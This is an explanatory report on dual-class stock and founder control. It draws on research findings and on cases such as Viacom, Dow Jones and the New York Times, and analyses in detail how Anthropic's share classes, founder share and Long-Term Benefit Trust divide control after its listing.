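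The exemption lets the founders of an AI safety company appoint colleagues who understand the technology and share the mission, without having to find a majority of independent directors. But it also means the board may have fewer people who might object if the founders abandon the mission. Exchange rules define independence mainly as freedom from ties to the company and its managers, so an independent director may know nothing about AI safety or care only about the share price.

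SpaceX also made its founder harder to challenge in court. It is a Texas company, and its bylaws require a shareholder to own 3% of the stock, worth about $53 billion at the listing valuation, before suing on the company's behalf. Shareholders of a listed Delaware public benefit corporation need $2 million of stock to sue over its balancing duty. The SpaceX bylaws also require shareholders to take disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration, and forbid them to sue as a group.

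### What large investors demand and what they buy

The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include large American pension funds, has opposed shares with unequal votes since 1985. It argues that a founder with secure control can miss the need for a change of strategy, according to The Star's *Explainer-From Meta to SpaceX* (2026). If a company does list with unequal votes, the council wants a sunset clause that ends the special voting rights within seven years of the IPO unless each class of shareholders votes to extend them. It wants stock exchanges to require these clauses, and it publishes a list of directors who approved unequal votes before their companies went public.

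Some asset managers hold a similar view. Neuberger Berman said in its *CIO Weekly Perspectives* that it had supported shareholder proposals for sunsets in 2026. It recommended that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic work towards the model of a company whose co-founders had scheduled an end to their own control. A seven-year sunset would protect investors from a founder whose judgement declines, but it would also return an AI company that listed in 2026 to one vote per share in 2033, whether or not the company had already made its most dangerous decisions.

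Proxy advisers, firms that tell institutional investors how to vote, also mostly favour equal votes. Institutional Shareholder Services, one of the two largest, has recommended voting against directors of companies with unequal votes unless the extra votes expire within seven years. Many mutual funds appear to agree. Field and Lowry (2022), whose work Adams and Ferreira review, found that funds were less likely to support directors of newly listed dual-class companies, and the pattern was stronger among funds that did not automatically follow the adviser. This opposition cannot remove a director if the founder has most of the votes, though it may embarrass the company.

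Index providers have more leverage, because funds that track an index must buy the shares in it. S&P Dow Jones Indices closed the S&P 500 to new companies with multiple share classes in 2017, after Snap's listing, but reopened it to them in 2023. By 2026 pension funds expected to own SpaceX shares whatever they thought of its charter. The comptrollers of New York City and New York State and the head of California's largest public pension fund told SpaceX that its admission to the main indices was nearly certain over time (Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, *Letter to SpaceX*).

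Investors who choose their own shares have been no stricter. *SpaceX IPO* (2026), a post on a securities lawyers' blog, describes their approach as "buy now, whine later" and cites a report that the asset manager BlackRock had ordered $5 billion of shares. Investors' stated policies are therefore little threat to a company whose shares are in high demand, though a less popular company may have to take them more seriously.

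### What unequal votes cost at the IPO

In theory, founders pay for their extra votes. Tallarita gives the example of a company worth $100 million with equal votes and $90 million with unequal votes. If investors recognise the difference, they pay the lower price, and the founders bear the $10 million loss. Founders will accept that loss only if control is worth at least that much to them, which it might be if they care about a mission.

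A growing share of companies go public with dual-class stock, which gives some shares more votes than others. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, counted 961 dual-class companies among 9,343 American IPOs from 1980 to 2025, or 10%. In 2025 alone, they made up 37 of 90, or 41%. Among technology companies, they went from 3 of 61 in 2004, when Google listed, to 15 of 31 in 2025. Adams and Ferreira get a lower overall figure for 2025, about 35%, partly because they leave out companies with a multi-class structure used mainly for tax reasons.

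Ritter also calculated what investors earned on companies that went public between 1980 and 2024. The three-year returns are measured from the closing price on the first day of trading. The last column compares each company with an older one that had a similar market value and price-to-book ratio.

| Type of company | Number | First-day gain | Three-year return | Compared with the market | Compared with similar companies |
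|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology, dual-class | 309 | 33.1% | 42.7% | +13.8 points | +18.6 points |
| Technology, single-class | 3,025 | 31.0% | 19.7% | −15.4 points | −2.4 points |
| Other, dual-class | 615 | 12.9% | 22.9% | −17.1 points | −12.1 points |
| Other, single-class | 5,304 | 11.9% | 17.0% | −25.8 points | −13.8 points |

The first-day gains are nearly the same for both kinds of company, so there is little sign that banks had to offer an extra discount to sell shares with weak votes. People who bought dual-class technology shares did well on average over the next three years, but this does not show that the founders kept control without giving up any money. High returns can mean that a company did better than investors expected, or that investors paid too little at the start because they disliked the structure. In the second case, the founders accepted a lower share price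 to keep control, and the buyers' later returns came partly from that discount.

Valuations at the time of listing are a more direct measure, but the results depend on the period. Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in a study that Adams and Ferreira review, found that among 2,622 IPOs from the 1990s, dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their earnings. Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste (2024) matched 563 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019 with similar single-class ones. At the end of the IPO year, the dual-class companies' market value was 3.20 times their assets, compared with 2.81 for the others, a premium of about 14%. The premium was limited to companies run by founders younger than 49, and it faded as companies aged. The earlier sample contained fewer technology companies led by their founders and more businesses that a parent company had partly sold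 off, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results.

### Why the price may not reflect the charter

Tallarita's evidence suggests that often nobody works out what founders' control costs investors, although the theory that founders pay for control assumes that somebody does. He collected the charters of 293 dual-class companies that listed between 1996 and 2022 and calculated each company's "control lock", the smallest stake with which holders of high-vote shares could keep half the votes if they used every power the charter gave them. Companies could have chosen from infinitely many arrangements, as Broughman (2025) notes in a response, but 62% had a control lock between 9% and 10%, which is what ten votes a share normally produces. Fewer than 7% required a stake above 20%.

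Founders, families and parent companies value control differently, so their terms should have varied more if each had negotiated its own. Tallarita also surveyed 37 senior lawyers who had worked on dual-class listings. Weighted by experience, only 13% thought the investment bank played an important part in choosing between equal and unequal votes, and only 2% reported a lot of resistance from investors to the number of votes per share. One lawyer recalled a company that asked its bank to estimate how much unequal votes would lower the share price, but the bank could not. The lawyers mostly steered founders towards what other companies had recently done.

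Sunset clauses, which end unequal voting rights, have changed more than voting ratios. Before 2011, 96% of the charters allowed unequal votes to last for the founder's lifetime or forever. From 2011 to 2022, 58% did. Companies may have little reason for the number of years they choose. One founder was ready to accept a sunset but dropped the clause after another founder told him that his company's choice "was completely random".

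Investors seem to accept the usual terms without much thought, which mostly helps an AI company that wants shares with ten votes each. It is less helpful to a company that wants a trust to elect its board or a committee that can halt its products. Lawyers told Tallarita that structures without a precedent cause problems, and there are few precedents for a mission guardian with real power. However, his survey reflects lawyers' impressions, and they may overestimate their own influence.

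### Why these figures do not show cause

Founders choose their voting structure, and those who can get the best terms tend to have the most promising companies. Aggarwal and colleagues (2022) found that founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had more money to invest, because the founders could threaten to stay private. A company that many investors want to own can get both a high price and unequal votes, without either causing the other.

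Timing distorts Ritter's comparison too. By his yearly counts, 48% of the dual-class technology companies in the table listed between 2015 and 2024, but only 7% of the single-class ones did, so the comparison is partly between recent technology companies and those of earlier decades. Subtracting the market's return does not fully correct for this, because technology shares can rise or fall much more than the market. A few big winners also matter in a group of 309, since one share that rose tenfold would add almost three percentage points to the average return.

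The main economic case for unequal votes also assumes that investors earn more by being patient. Chemmanur and Jiao (2012) modelled a founder who can choose between a project that succeeds quickly and a more valuable one that looks disappointing at first. With equal votes, the founder may choose the quick project for fear of being replaced. Extra votes remove that fear, but they also protect a poor manager who makes little effort. Investors who find this argument convincing accept weak votes because they expect higher returns in the end. But a founder who permanently shelves a dangerous model may never make up the lost income, and neither Ritter's data on returns nor Tallarita's on charters shows how much less investors would pay for shares if they expected the founder to use the extra votes that way.

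## Anthropic's listing: who can overrule whom

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust picks four directors, and shareholders pick the other three in a general vote, which also decides mergers, charter changes and most other questions put to shareholders. The seven founders hold a majority of the general vote through a single share, so public investors control neither group of seats.

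Those investors still paid about $93.5 billion in the public offering, buying 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026). That is $12.2 billion more than the record sum first reported, because the banks running the sale used an option to buy another 147 million shares. With the private sale to seven technology companies, the total came to nearly $120 billion. Zinner notes that about $2 billion of this went to existing shareholders who sold stock.

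### Five classes of stock

Anthropic described five classes of common stock in its registration statement. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains how long the special classes last.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and most other investors | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes | Nothing; it cannot convert into another class |
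| N | Mainly Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Same as Class A | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None | Fewer than three founders in the LLC for 90 days |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None | No end date |
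| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | None | The holder loses it on joining a competitor |

Anthropic put 846.8 million Class N shares, which carry no general vote, into a Public Benefit Fund. Those shares were about 5% of the company and worth about $70 billion at the offer price. The fund can give to nonprofits or support Anthropic's mission in other ways, according to Bilanz. Amazon and Google hold another 28% of the company in Class N, so at least a third of Anthropic's stock has no general vote. Buyers in the public offering got less than 7% of the company and about 5% of the general vote.

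The trust's Class T share gives it power only over the board. The New York Times Company has a similar arrangement, in which one class of stock elects most of the directors and a family trust holds nearly all of that class. The family shares in the newspaper's profits, however, while Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Zinner found that the final prospectus requires an additional approval for one of the Anthropic trust's four seats. Without it, the trust could fill only three seats, the same number as the founders.

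Class E lets employees vote on what Popular AI calls "specified protections", but not elect directors or vote on ordinary shareholder proposals.

### How the founder share keeps its majority

The number of votes on the Class F share rises and falls with the number of Class A votes. If Class A holders have V votes between them, the founder share has

(0.501 / 0.499) × V ≈ 1.004 V

With 11 billion Class A votes, the founder share carries about 11.04 billion votes, or 50.1% of the total. If Anthropic sells another 1 billion Class A shares, the founder share's votes rise to about 12.05 billion, and the founders still have 50.1%. The founder share also gains votes when a business partner sells its non-voting stock. If Amazon sold its whole stake to outsiders, about 2.5 billion shares would gain a vote, and the founder share would gain about as many votes.

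The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Together, these roughly 1.68 billion shares make up 10% of the company and roughly 15% of Class A. Adding those votes to the founder share gives them nearly 58% of the general vote. After they give away the 80% of their stock they have pledged, they will still have between 51% and 52% of that vote. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares of two charities under proxies they cannot revoke, according to Rijo.

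### Why ten votes a share would not have been enough

With ordinary ten-vote shares, the founders would have lost control by keeping their pledge. If every share in the company votes, founders with 10% of the company and ten votes a share would start with about 53% of the votes. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would own 2% of the company and have about 17% of the votes. To keep a majority, they would need about 50 votes a share.

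That assumption understates the founders' share of the votes, because Class N shares carry no votes. If a third of the company's stock is non-voting, the founders would start with about 64% of the votes and end with a little under 25%. They would lose their majority either way, and each sale of Class N stock to an outsider would reduce their percentage further.

The founder share lets founders give money away and still keep control. According to Lichtenberg, a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how the LLC votes. At the offer price, each founder's original stake was worth about $20 billion, so the remaining 2% would be worth about $400 million. If all seven gave away that much, together they would own 0.2% of the company and still hold half the general vote.

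Such founders could refuse a profitable but dangerous project and lose little money compared with the other shareholders. They would also bear only 0.2% of any loss from managing the company badly, and the others could not outvote them.

### When the founders disagree or leave

The LLC's members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the founder share, so four people can control all of its votes. If no majority agrees, the LLC generally has to divide the votes in the same proportion as Class A holders do, which means the founder share doesn't change the result.

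Public investors can therefore decide a general vote when the founders are deadlocked, although the founders' own stock makes up about 15% of Class A. A deadlock is unlikely with seven founders, because at least one would have to abstain on a yes-or-no question. It becomes more likely when an even number of founders remains.

The founder share doesn't end until 90 days after five of the seven founders have left the LLC. If each founder had a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, that would take about 11 years on average. As founders leave, fewer people could control the vote. With three founders left, two of them could cast 50.1% of the general vote.

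Once the founder share ends, only Class A holders have the general vote. They can elect three directors, while the trust keeps its four seats. Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic from that point.

The board will also become staggered at that point, KSL reported. Its directors will be split into three groups of similar size and serve three-year terms, so shareholders will elect only one group a year. Companies once widely adopted this system to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders.

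With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members. If the trust had also lost its rights by then, a hostile buyer with most of the Class A stock would need two annual elections to win a majority of the board. Delaware law normally allows shareholders to remove directors from a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct, so the buyer could not shorten the wait by dismissing them.

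### Dismissing the chief executive

The board can dismiss Dario Amodei by a simple majority. If every seat is filled, the trust's four directors can dismiss him even if the other three object. The founders cannot reverse the decision through a general vote, because that vote fills only three seats.

The trustees cannot dismiss him themselves. If one of their directors took his side, he would stay, and they would have to replace that director and try again. An empty trust seat would also protect him, because a three-to-three vote would leave him in office.

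A board that dismissed him would still need the founders' votes. Anthropic cannot merge, amend its charter or create more shares than the charter authorises without shareholder approval, which the founders could refuse each time. That is a serious threat to a company that expects to keep raising money.

The founders could also appeal to the staff. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees had no vote and threatened to leave for Microsoft instead. Under Class E, Anthropic's employees have a vote on some matters but lose it if they join a competitor, so those who wanted to use it would have a reason to stay.

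### Delaying a model

Delaware law leaves business decisions, including when to release a model, to the board and the executives it appoints. Shareholders do not vote on these decisions, so the founders' 50.1% gives them no direct say. Four directors can order a delay, but the trustees cannot.

Executives can also hold a model back without waiting for the board. Directors who wanted to release it anyway would have to order the executives to do so and dismiss them if they refused. A model is therefore released only if the executives are willing and a majority of the board does not stop them, which favours caution whenever either group is worried.

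The structure is less useful when both groups fail to recognize a danger. The trust could elect more cautious directors, but only if it learned of the danger in time. The directors might also learn of it late if management released the model without consulting them.

### Selling the company

Under Delaware's ordinary rules, a merger needs approval first from the board and then from the holders of a majority of the outstanding votes. The trust's four directors can block it in the board vote, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. If both groups agree, their consent is enough even if every public shareholder objects, unless the charter requires a larger majority.

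A hostile buyer could bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly from shareholders. But even if it bought every Class A share, it would have 49.9% of the general vote and could not elect any directors while the founders were united.

Friendly offers are a harder test. A buyer who paid 25% more than the offer price would add about $5 billion to the value of each founder's original stake. The trustees would gain nothing, so they would have less reason to favour a sale. Anthropic could also license a single powerful model to another company without selling itself. Such a licence would probably not need a shareholder vote, and the board would be the main check on it.

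### Changing the public purpose

Anthropic's stated purpose is part of its charter, so changing it takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Public investors cannot start this process. If the founders and the trust's directors agree on a change, public investors can block it only if the charter requires more than an ordinary majority.

A higher threshold would give them some power. If an amendment needed two-thirds of the general vote, the founders, with their current stock, would have to win over about a fifth of the votes they do not hold. After giving away 80% of their stock, they would need almost a third. Employees could also block an amendment that affected one of the protections on which Class E votes.

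Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to a holder with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, KSL reported. But directors with very different priorities could satisfy that duty, so this protects the mission less well than the duty itself.

### Ending the trust

Before the listing, stockholders could overrule the trust with an 85% vote or with separate votes by group. The five new classes have replaced those groups. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them.

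They could not do this through an ordinary charter amendment, because the board has to propose one and the trust can replace most of the board. Delaware law also gives each class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm its special rights, and the trust is the only holder of Class T. Any power to overrule the trustees must therefore already be in the charter or in the agreement that governs the trust. Before the listing, loops described it as part of the trust agreement.

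The trust's security now depends heavily on how many employees must agree. If half of the Class E votes were enough, the founders would have to persuade a majority of the people who work for them. If they needed 85%, just over 15% of the votes could preserve the trust. The required share can't be inferred from the old 85% threshold, which counted the general votes of all stockholders rather than employees' votes.

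Employees can in some ways judge a dispute about safety better than outside investors can. Some of them build and test the models, and many will know whether the trustees have misunderstood a risk. But they depend on the founders for their jobs, and those who own stock would gain from a higher share price. Both would be reasons to side with management in a dispute over an expensive delay.

Anthropic could also end the trust by merging into a new company whose charter had no Class T. Delaware's separate class vote applies to amendments but not automatically to mergers, so the trust would have its own vote only if a specific clause gave it one. The founders and the trust's four directors would have to cooperate, since the board must approve any merger. If those directors supported the merger against the trustees' wishes, the trustees would have to find out and replace them before the board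 approved it.

### Why Anthropic divided control

Anthropic says its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL. They started the company to pursue that mission and know the technology better than most directors could. On this argument, outside shareholders who can replace the company's leaders are the greater danger, and the founder share removes that danger as long as enough founders stay.

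Anthropic set up the trust to address a different worry, that its directors would be accountable only to stockholders at "key junctures", when the company's decisions would affect far more than the company itself. Founders can misjudge such moments, especially when a rival is about to overtake them. The trust's board majority also does not depend on the founders staying. Anthropic says it included terms under which the trust can lose its special shares because it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change".

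Dividing control between the founders and the trust has a practical advantage over giving it all to either group. The founders' votes would still keep out a hostile buyer if the trust left board seats empty again, and the trust could still put together a board majority that cared about safety if the founders lost interest in it.

The founders can join with employees to overrule the trust, but the trust has no similar way to cancel the founder share. It can only use its board seats, for example to have the founders dismissed as executives, and a dismissed founder would not necessarily lose a place in the LLC.

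### The objections

Critics say the structure gives too few people too much power. Popular AI points out that a small group's judgments on safety, access and acceptable use may shape Claude for years. The trust's board majority checks the founders' power. But the founders run the company day to day, choose three directors and employ the people whose votes could help them overrule the trust.

The founders also have some influence over who becomes a trustee. They helped select the first trustees, and the legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could either help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. Only one of those original trustees remains, but management can still try to influence who joins.

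Since the listing, the trustees have had to notify the board's nominating and governance committee before they appoint a new trustee. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. She can do so because the trust's right to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. She cannot veto a new trustee, but the advance notice gives her a chance to lobby against the appointment.

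Trustees can renew one another's one-year terms without limit. This lets them build up knowledge of the company, but a trustee who wants to remain must stay on good terms with the others. A group that had grown too close to management could also keep itself in office for decades.

Mowshowitz has a different complaint, that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. This matters less while several technically expert founders are in charge. Once they leave, trustees with backgrounds mostly in policy, health and finance would choose a majority of the board, with no founder share alongside them.

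Anthropic warned that public shareholders, who hold Class A stock, generally cannot affect the outcome of a shareholder vote, "regardless of how they vote". When the founders agree, public shareholders can do little except sell their shares or sue over breaches of duty. They can decide a vote only when the founders are deadlocked.

Anthropic's defence is that investors knew the terms when they bought. The strong opening on Nasdaq suggests that the terms put off few buyers. The next day the shares fell back almost to $83 before closing at $88.91, about 7% above the offer price. Neither price isolates investors' view of the voting rules, because investors were also judging Anthropic's growth and spending. The defence is also weaker for people who own the stock through a pension or index fund, because they did not choose to buy Anthropic in particular and the fund may have to hold it.

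### Whether investors should be able to dismiss the trustees

Fried and Reiter argued for letting investors dismiss a company's mission guardians, using Anthropic before its listing as their main example. The listing has moved much of that power from outside investors to the founders and employees.

The threat of dismissal may still restrain the trustees. Founders and employees who own stock lose money when the share price falls, so they share some of the investors' interests. A 10% fall from $83 would reduce the value of each founder's original stake by about $2 billion. Trustees who ordered a long halt for a weak reason could expect both groups to consider removing them.

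But the trustees may need to restrain the founders themselves. Suppose the founders want to release a model quickly because a rival is about to launch its own, and the trust's directors think the tests show a serious danger. Most employees side with the founders, as most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman. The founders and employees could then remove the trust's power to stop the release. Anthropic's insiders would have better information than outside investors, but they would also have made the disputed decision.

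Investors have the opposite problem if the founders agree with the trustees. Suppose both support a two-year pause that outside shareholders consider pointless. Even if every outside shareholder wanted to dismiss the trustees, they could not outvote the founders. Investors would then lose Fried's protection and depend on the founders' judgement and whatever financial stake the founders have kept. As the founders give their shares away, a pause will cost them less, and they will have less reason to side with investors.

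A safety company might consider that an advantage, since its founders could support a costly pause without fearing a shareholder revolt. For investors worried about guardians who go too far, it strengthens the case for letting a court or independent panel dismiss a trustee for misconduct or neglect. This power would also protect the public from a trustee who had stopped doing the job but whom the founders and employees were content to keep.

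## Why control of a listed company tends to end

Founders who take a company public with high-vote shares can often, in principle, keep control for the rest of their lives. How long they actually keep it depends on share prices, deaths, family quarrels and the terms of the charter.

### The case for an expiry date

The law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel argued in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that unequal votes become harder to justify each year after the IPO. Even if the founder is the best leader at the start, that advantage is likely to fade as the founder ages and the industry changes. The founders of Snap were 26 and 28 when it listed, so they could control it for fifty years or more.

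Founders also tend to sell shares over time while keeping most of their votes. A founder who sells down from 40% of a company to 5% bears five cents of every dollar it wastes instead of 40, so using the company for private ends costs the founder much less.

Bebchuk and Kastiel add that a founder in this position has little reason to give up the extra votes. Suppose equal votes would raise a company's value from $100 billion to $110 billion, and the founder values control at $2 billion. A founder with 30% of the shares would gain $3 billion from equal votes and should agree to them. A founder with 10% would gain only $1 billion and should refuse, although the other shareholders would then miss out on $9 billion. They therefore want unequal votes to expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders with no ties to the controller vote to extend them.

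The paper's main example is the media company Viacom. Sumner Redstone bought it in a hostile takeover and in 1990 gave it two classes of shares. By 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer stand, read or speak coherently. Outside investors owned about 90% of the equity but had no say in who would replace him. The parties settled before a court could rule on whether he was competent.

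This is an argument that control should not last, and it implies that founders will hold on for too long unless something forces them out. The Redstones kept control for 35 years under the two-class structure, and no sunset clause ended it. Sumner Redstone died in 2020, and his daughter Shari took over a combined Viacom and CBS, later renamed Paramount. Paramount cut its dividend in 2023, which put the family's holding company under financial strain, and in August 2025 the family sold control to the film company Skydance.

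### How dual-class companies age

*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2022) tested the prediction by following dual-class companies after their IPOs. At first, these companies were valued 14% higher than similar companies with equal votes, but the premium shrank and became a discount after seven to nine years. In the long run, a dual-class company with $10 billion of assets was worth roughly $2 billion less than a comparable one with equal votes.

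The gap between insiders' votes and their financial stake also widened, as Bebchuk and Kastiel had predicted. Insiders' share of the votes exceeded their share of the equity by an average of 14.7 percentage points at the end of the IPO year and 22.7 points eight years later. Companies where the gap had grown lost considerably more value than comparable single-class companies. The loss was smaller and not statistically significant at companies where the gap had not grown.

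*Sticking around Too Long* (Kim and Michaely, 2019) found a similar pattern among 920 dual-class companies between 1971 and 2015. Those listed for less than 12 years were worth 9% more than comparable single-class companies, but their value fell by 10% more as they matured. Their profit margins, labour productivity and pace of innovation also declined more. Share prices rose by 4.4% when mature companies announced a switch to equal votes, but did not move significantly when young companies did.

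As with valuations at the IPO, these patterns do not prove that unequal votes cause the loss of value, because fashionable companies can demand unequal votes and then lose value when the fashion passes. Kim and Michaely addressed part of this problem by comparing companies with similar valuations at the IPO, and still found that the dual-class ones lost more value. *The Control Risk Premium* offers another explanation, that investors pay less for these shares because family control is risky, not because the family exploits them. The evidence gives reason to doubt that a founder's control stays valuable to investors forever, but it is too weak to show when that value ends. In two of the three extra checks that Cremers and colleagues ran, the discount appeared only after nine years or more.

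### How often control ends, and when

Few companies give up unequal voting rights voluntarily. Of the 695 dual-class companies that Cremers and colleagues identified, 124 (18%) switched to equal voting rights within nine years, most often between the fourth and sixth years. Kim and Michaely found that 56 of 373 companies (15%) that listed between 1994 and 2015 had switched.

Many more dual-class companies disappear. Cremers and colleagues had ownership data for 497 of them at the end of the IPO year.

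| Eight years after the IPO | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still in the data with unequal votes | 199 | 40% |
| Had switched to equal votes | 107 | 22% |
| Had left the data for other reasons | 191 | 38% |

The last group includes companies that failed or were acquired. It also includes companies that listed too late to reach their eighth year before the study ended in 2019, so the true proportion that kept unequal votes for eight years is probably higher than 40%.

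Founders often stay at the company even when they no longer run it. Eight years after the IPO, founders who had been in a top job at listing still held a leadership role, sometimes only as directors, at 88% of dual-class companies and 76% of others. Adams and Ferreira found no evidence that chief executives of dual-class companies keep that job longer. Both findings can hold because a founder can hire a new chief executive and keep enough votes to dismiss that person.

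Sunset clauses rarely force the controller out. Kim and Michaely found one in 66% of dual-class charters, but only 6.4% set a date. Most of the rest took effect only if the controllers chose to transfer or sell enough shares. Dates have become more common. *The Problem of Sunsets* (Fisch and Solomon, 2019) cites a study of 139 companies by Winden (2018), in which 32% of those that listed from 2010 onwards had a date. But as of 2018, the Council of Institutional Investors knew of only three companies whose unequal voting had ended on such a date. More must have followed, since the most common periods are seven and ten years.

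### How controllers lose their hold

Selling shares is the most common way to lose control. The review site Yelp went public in 2012 with a clause that would end unequal voting rights after seven years, or sooner if high-vote shares fell below 10% of the total. They fell below that level in 2016. Mark Pincus, the founder of the games company Zynga, had 70 votes a share and could have kept control with less than 3% of the company, but he voluntarily gave up those votes in 2018 as he withdrew from management.

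High-vote shares can also make it easier to sell control deliberately. Adams and Ferreira review a theory in which the founder knows better than the buyer what the company is worth. Under equal votes, a founder must sell about half the company to hand over a majority, and the two may not agree on a price for that much stock. With ten votes a share, selling about 9% is enough, so there is less to haggle over. This works only if the shares keep their extra votes after the sale. Founders who want control to stay with people committed to a mission therefore have reason to make the extra votes end when the shares are sold.

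When a founder dies, control passes to people who may not share the founder's abilities or beliefs. Fisch and Solomon note that Facebook and Snap let their founders leave high-vote shares to their heirs. Heirs may also have to sell shares to pay estate tax. In Winden's sample, 48 companies had a clause ending unequal voting rights when the founder died, became incapacitated or left, and 91 did not.

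Lawsuits seldom end a founder's control outright, because investors knew the voting rules when they bought their shares, but they can stop a founder from extending it. In 2017 Facebook planned to issue non-voting shares, which would have let Mark Zuckerberg give away most of his stake and keep his voting majority. It dropped the plan shortly before a trial over it. Shareholders also protest by making proposals at annual meetings, though a controller with most of the votes can defeat them all. *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares* (2026) reports that proposals about unequal votes nearly tripled between 2021 and 2023 compared with the average for the previous decade.

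Voting control gives owners less protection when the business needs capital. The Graham family controlled The Washington Post Company through high-vote shares and had no public quarrel over that control. But the newspaper's revenue had fallen for years, and in 2013 the family decided that a richer owner could do more for the paper. The family kept control of the company but sold the newspaper to Jeff Bezos for $250 million.

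### How the Bancrofts sold Dow Jones

The Bancroft family inherited control of Dow Jones, publisher of The Wall Street Journal, from Clarence Barron, who had taken it over in 1902. No Bancroft had run the company since 1933. By 2007 the family had about three dozen adult members. They owned roughly a quarter of the company but had 64% of the votes, because their special shares carried ten votes each.

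That April, Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation offered $60 a share, or about $5 billion, for the company. The shares had been trading at about $36. When the offer became public on May 1, family members and trustees holding slightly more than half of all the votes said they would reject it. Many relatives feared that Murdoch would interfere with the Journal's reporting.

The family's majority was less secure than it looked. If every outside shareholder supported the sale, Murdoch needed only another 14% of the total vote, less than a quarter of the family's votes. The Bancrofts had also divided their shares among many trusts with different trustees and beneficiaries. Trustees of an ordinary family trust have to look after the beneficiaries' money, so they had good reason to fear a lawsuit if they refused such a high price.

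Relatives who lived on dividends had a strong reason to sell. Dow Jones paid $1 a share each year, while $60 in government bonds yielding 5% would have paid $3. The family had also been arguing for a decade, since two younger members publicly criticised the company's performance in 1997.

By July 31, family members and trustees with about 37% of the company's votes had committed to the sale. In December shareholders approved it with just over 60% of the votes. The relatives who still objected had too few votes to block it on their own.

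The family obtained a promise to protect the newspaper, which let a committee of five outsiders veto the hiring or firing of the Journal's top editors. Four months after the takeover, the Journal's managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure, and the committee complained that the company had not told it in time. Like the independent directors at Ben & Jerry's, the committee had a contractual veto, but the owner held all the votes.

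The Bancrofts did very well as investors by selling Dow Jones to News Corporation, which in early 2009 wrote down the company's value by $2.8 billion, about half of what it had paid. But the family could no longer protect the Journal's independence after the sale, so a guardian concerned only with that independence would have judged the sale differently.

### Why the Times stayed in the family

The descendants of Adolph Ochs, who bought The New York Times in 1896, also faced pressure from investors in 2007. At that year's annual meeting, holders of about 42% of the ordinary shares withheld their votes from directors after a Morgan Stanley fund manager campaigned against the family's control. The protest changed little, because ordinary shares elect only about 30% of the board and the family's special shares elect the rest.

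The financial crisis was a harder test. In 2009 the company suspended its dividend for more than four years and borrowed $250 million from the Mexican billionaire Carlos Slim at 14% interest. Slim also received the right to buy ordinary shares, but none of the special ones. The loan was expensive, but the family did not sell and kept control.

Unlike the Bancrofts, the Ochs-Sulzberger family had put nearly all its special shares into a single trust. The trustees must keep the shares unless they decide that selling would better serve the trust's main aim of preserving the newspaper's independence. A family member who needs cash therefore cannot sell part of the family's control to an outsider, and trustees who reject a high bid can cite the trust's terms to justify their decision.

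The trust will end 21 years after the death of the last family member who was alive in December 1990. If a family member who was a baby then lives to 90, the trust will end around 2101.

Two families are too few to show that the trust made the difference. The Sulzbergers were also far more involved in the business. A. G. Sulzberger, who became publisher in 2018, belongs to the fifth generation to lead the newspaper, so the family stood to lose more than dividends. And no bidder publicly made them an offer like Murdoch's. The trust can keep the family's votes together when some relatives disagree, but the trustees are relatives themselves, so it would protect the newspaper much less if the whole family lost interest.

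### The defence of lasting control

Critics of Bebchuk and Kastiel think the pair underestimate what a founder can do with secure control. In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), the law professors Goshen and Hamdani argued that founders often want control to pursue a plan that others doubt, not to enrich themselves at investors' expense. They call this plan an "idiosyncratic vision", a business strategy that the founder sincerely believes will earn above-market returns. Investors may be unable to verify the plan, and after a setback they cannot easily tell whether the founder is incompetent or unlucky.

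Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. Investors controlled his first two car companies and wanted to start selling quickly, while Ford wanted to keep improving his design. They closed the first and replaced him at the second, which became Cadillac. Ford insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company, and made it one of the great business successes of the century. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the example does not show that founders are usually right, since Cadillac succeeded without him.

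Their argument only partly supports control by founders with small stakes. They prefer a controller who owns a large part of the company, because that person bears much of the loss from any mistake. In their comparison of ownership structures, dual-class stock gives founders great freedom but exposes investors to the highest risk of abuse and bad management.

Fisch and Solomon object to ending unequal voting rights on a fixed date, though they take no side on whether such rights are good for companies. Nobody can know at the IPO how long a founder's plan will take or when the founder will stop running the company well. Companies have chosen periods from three to twenty years, with little sign that they based the length on their founders' circumstances. The software company Workday chose twenty years when its founders were 71 and 46, so they would be 91 and 66 when the period ended.

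Founders who know when their control will end also change their behavior as that date approaches. They may sell control while they can still get a high price for it, take excessive risks or save their best ideas for another company.

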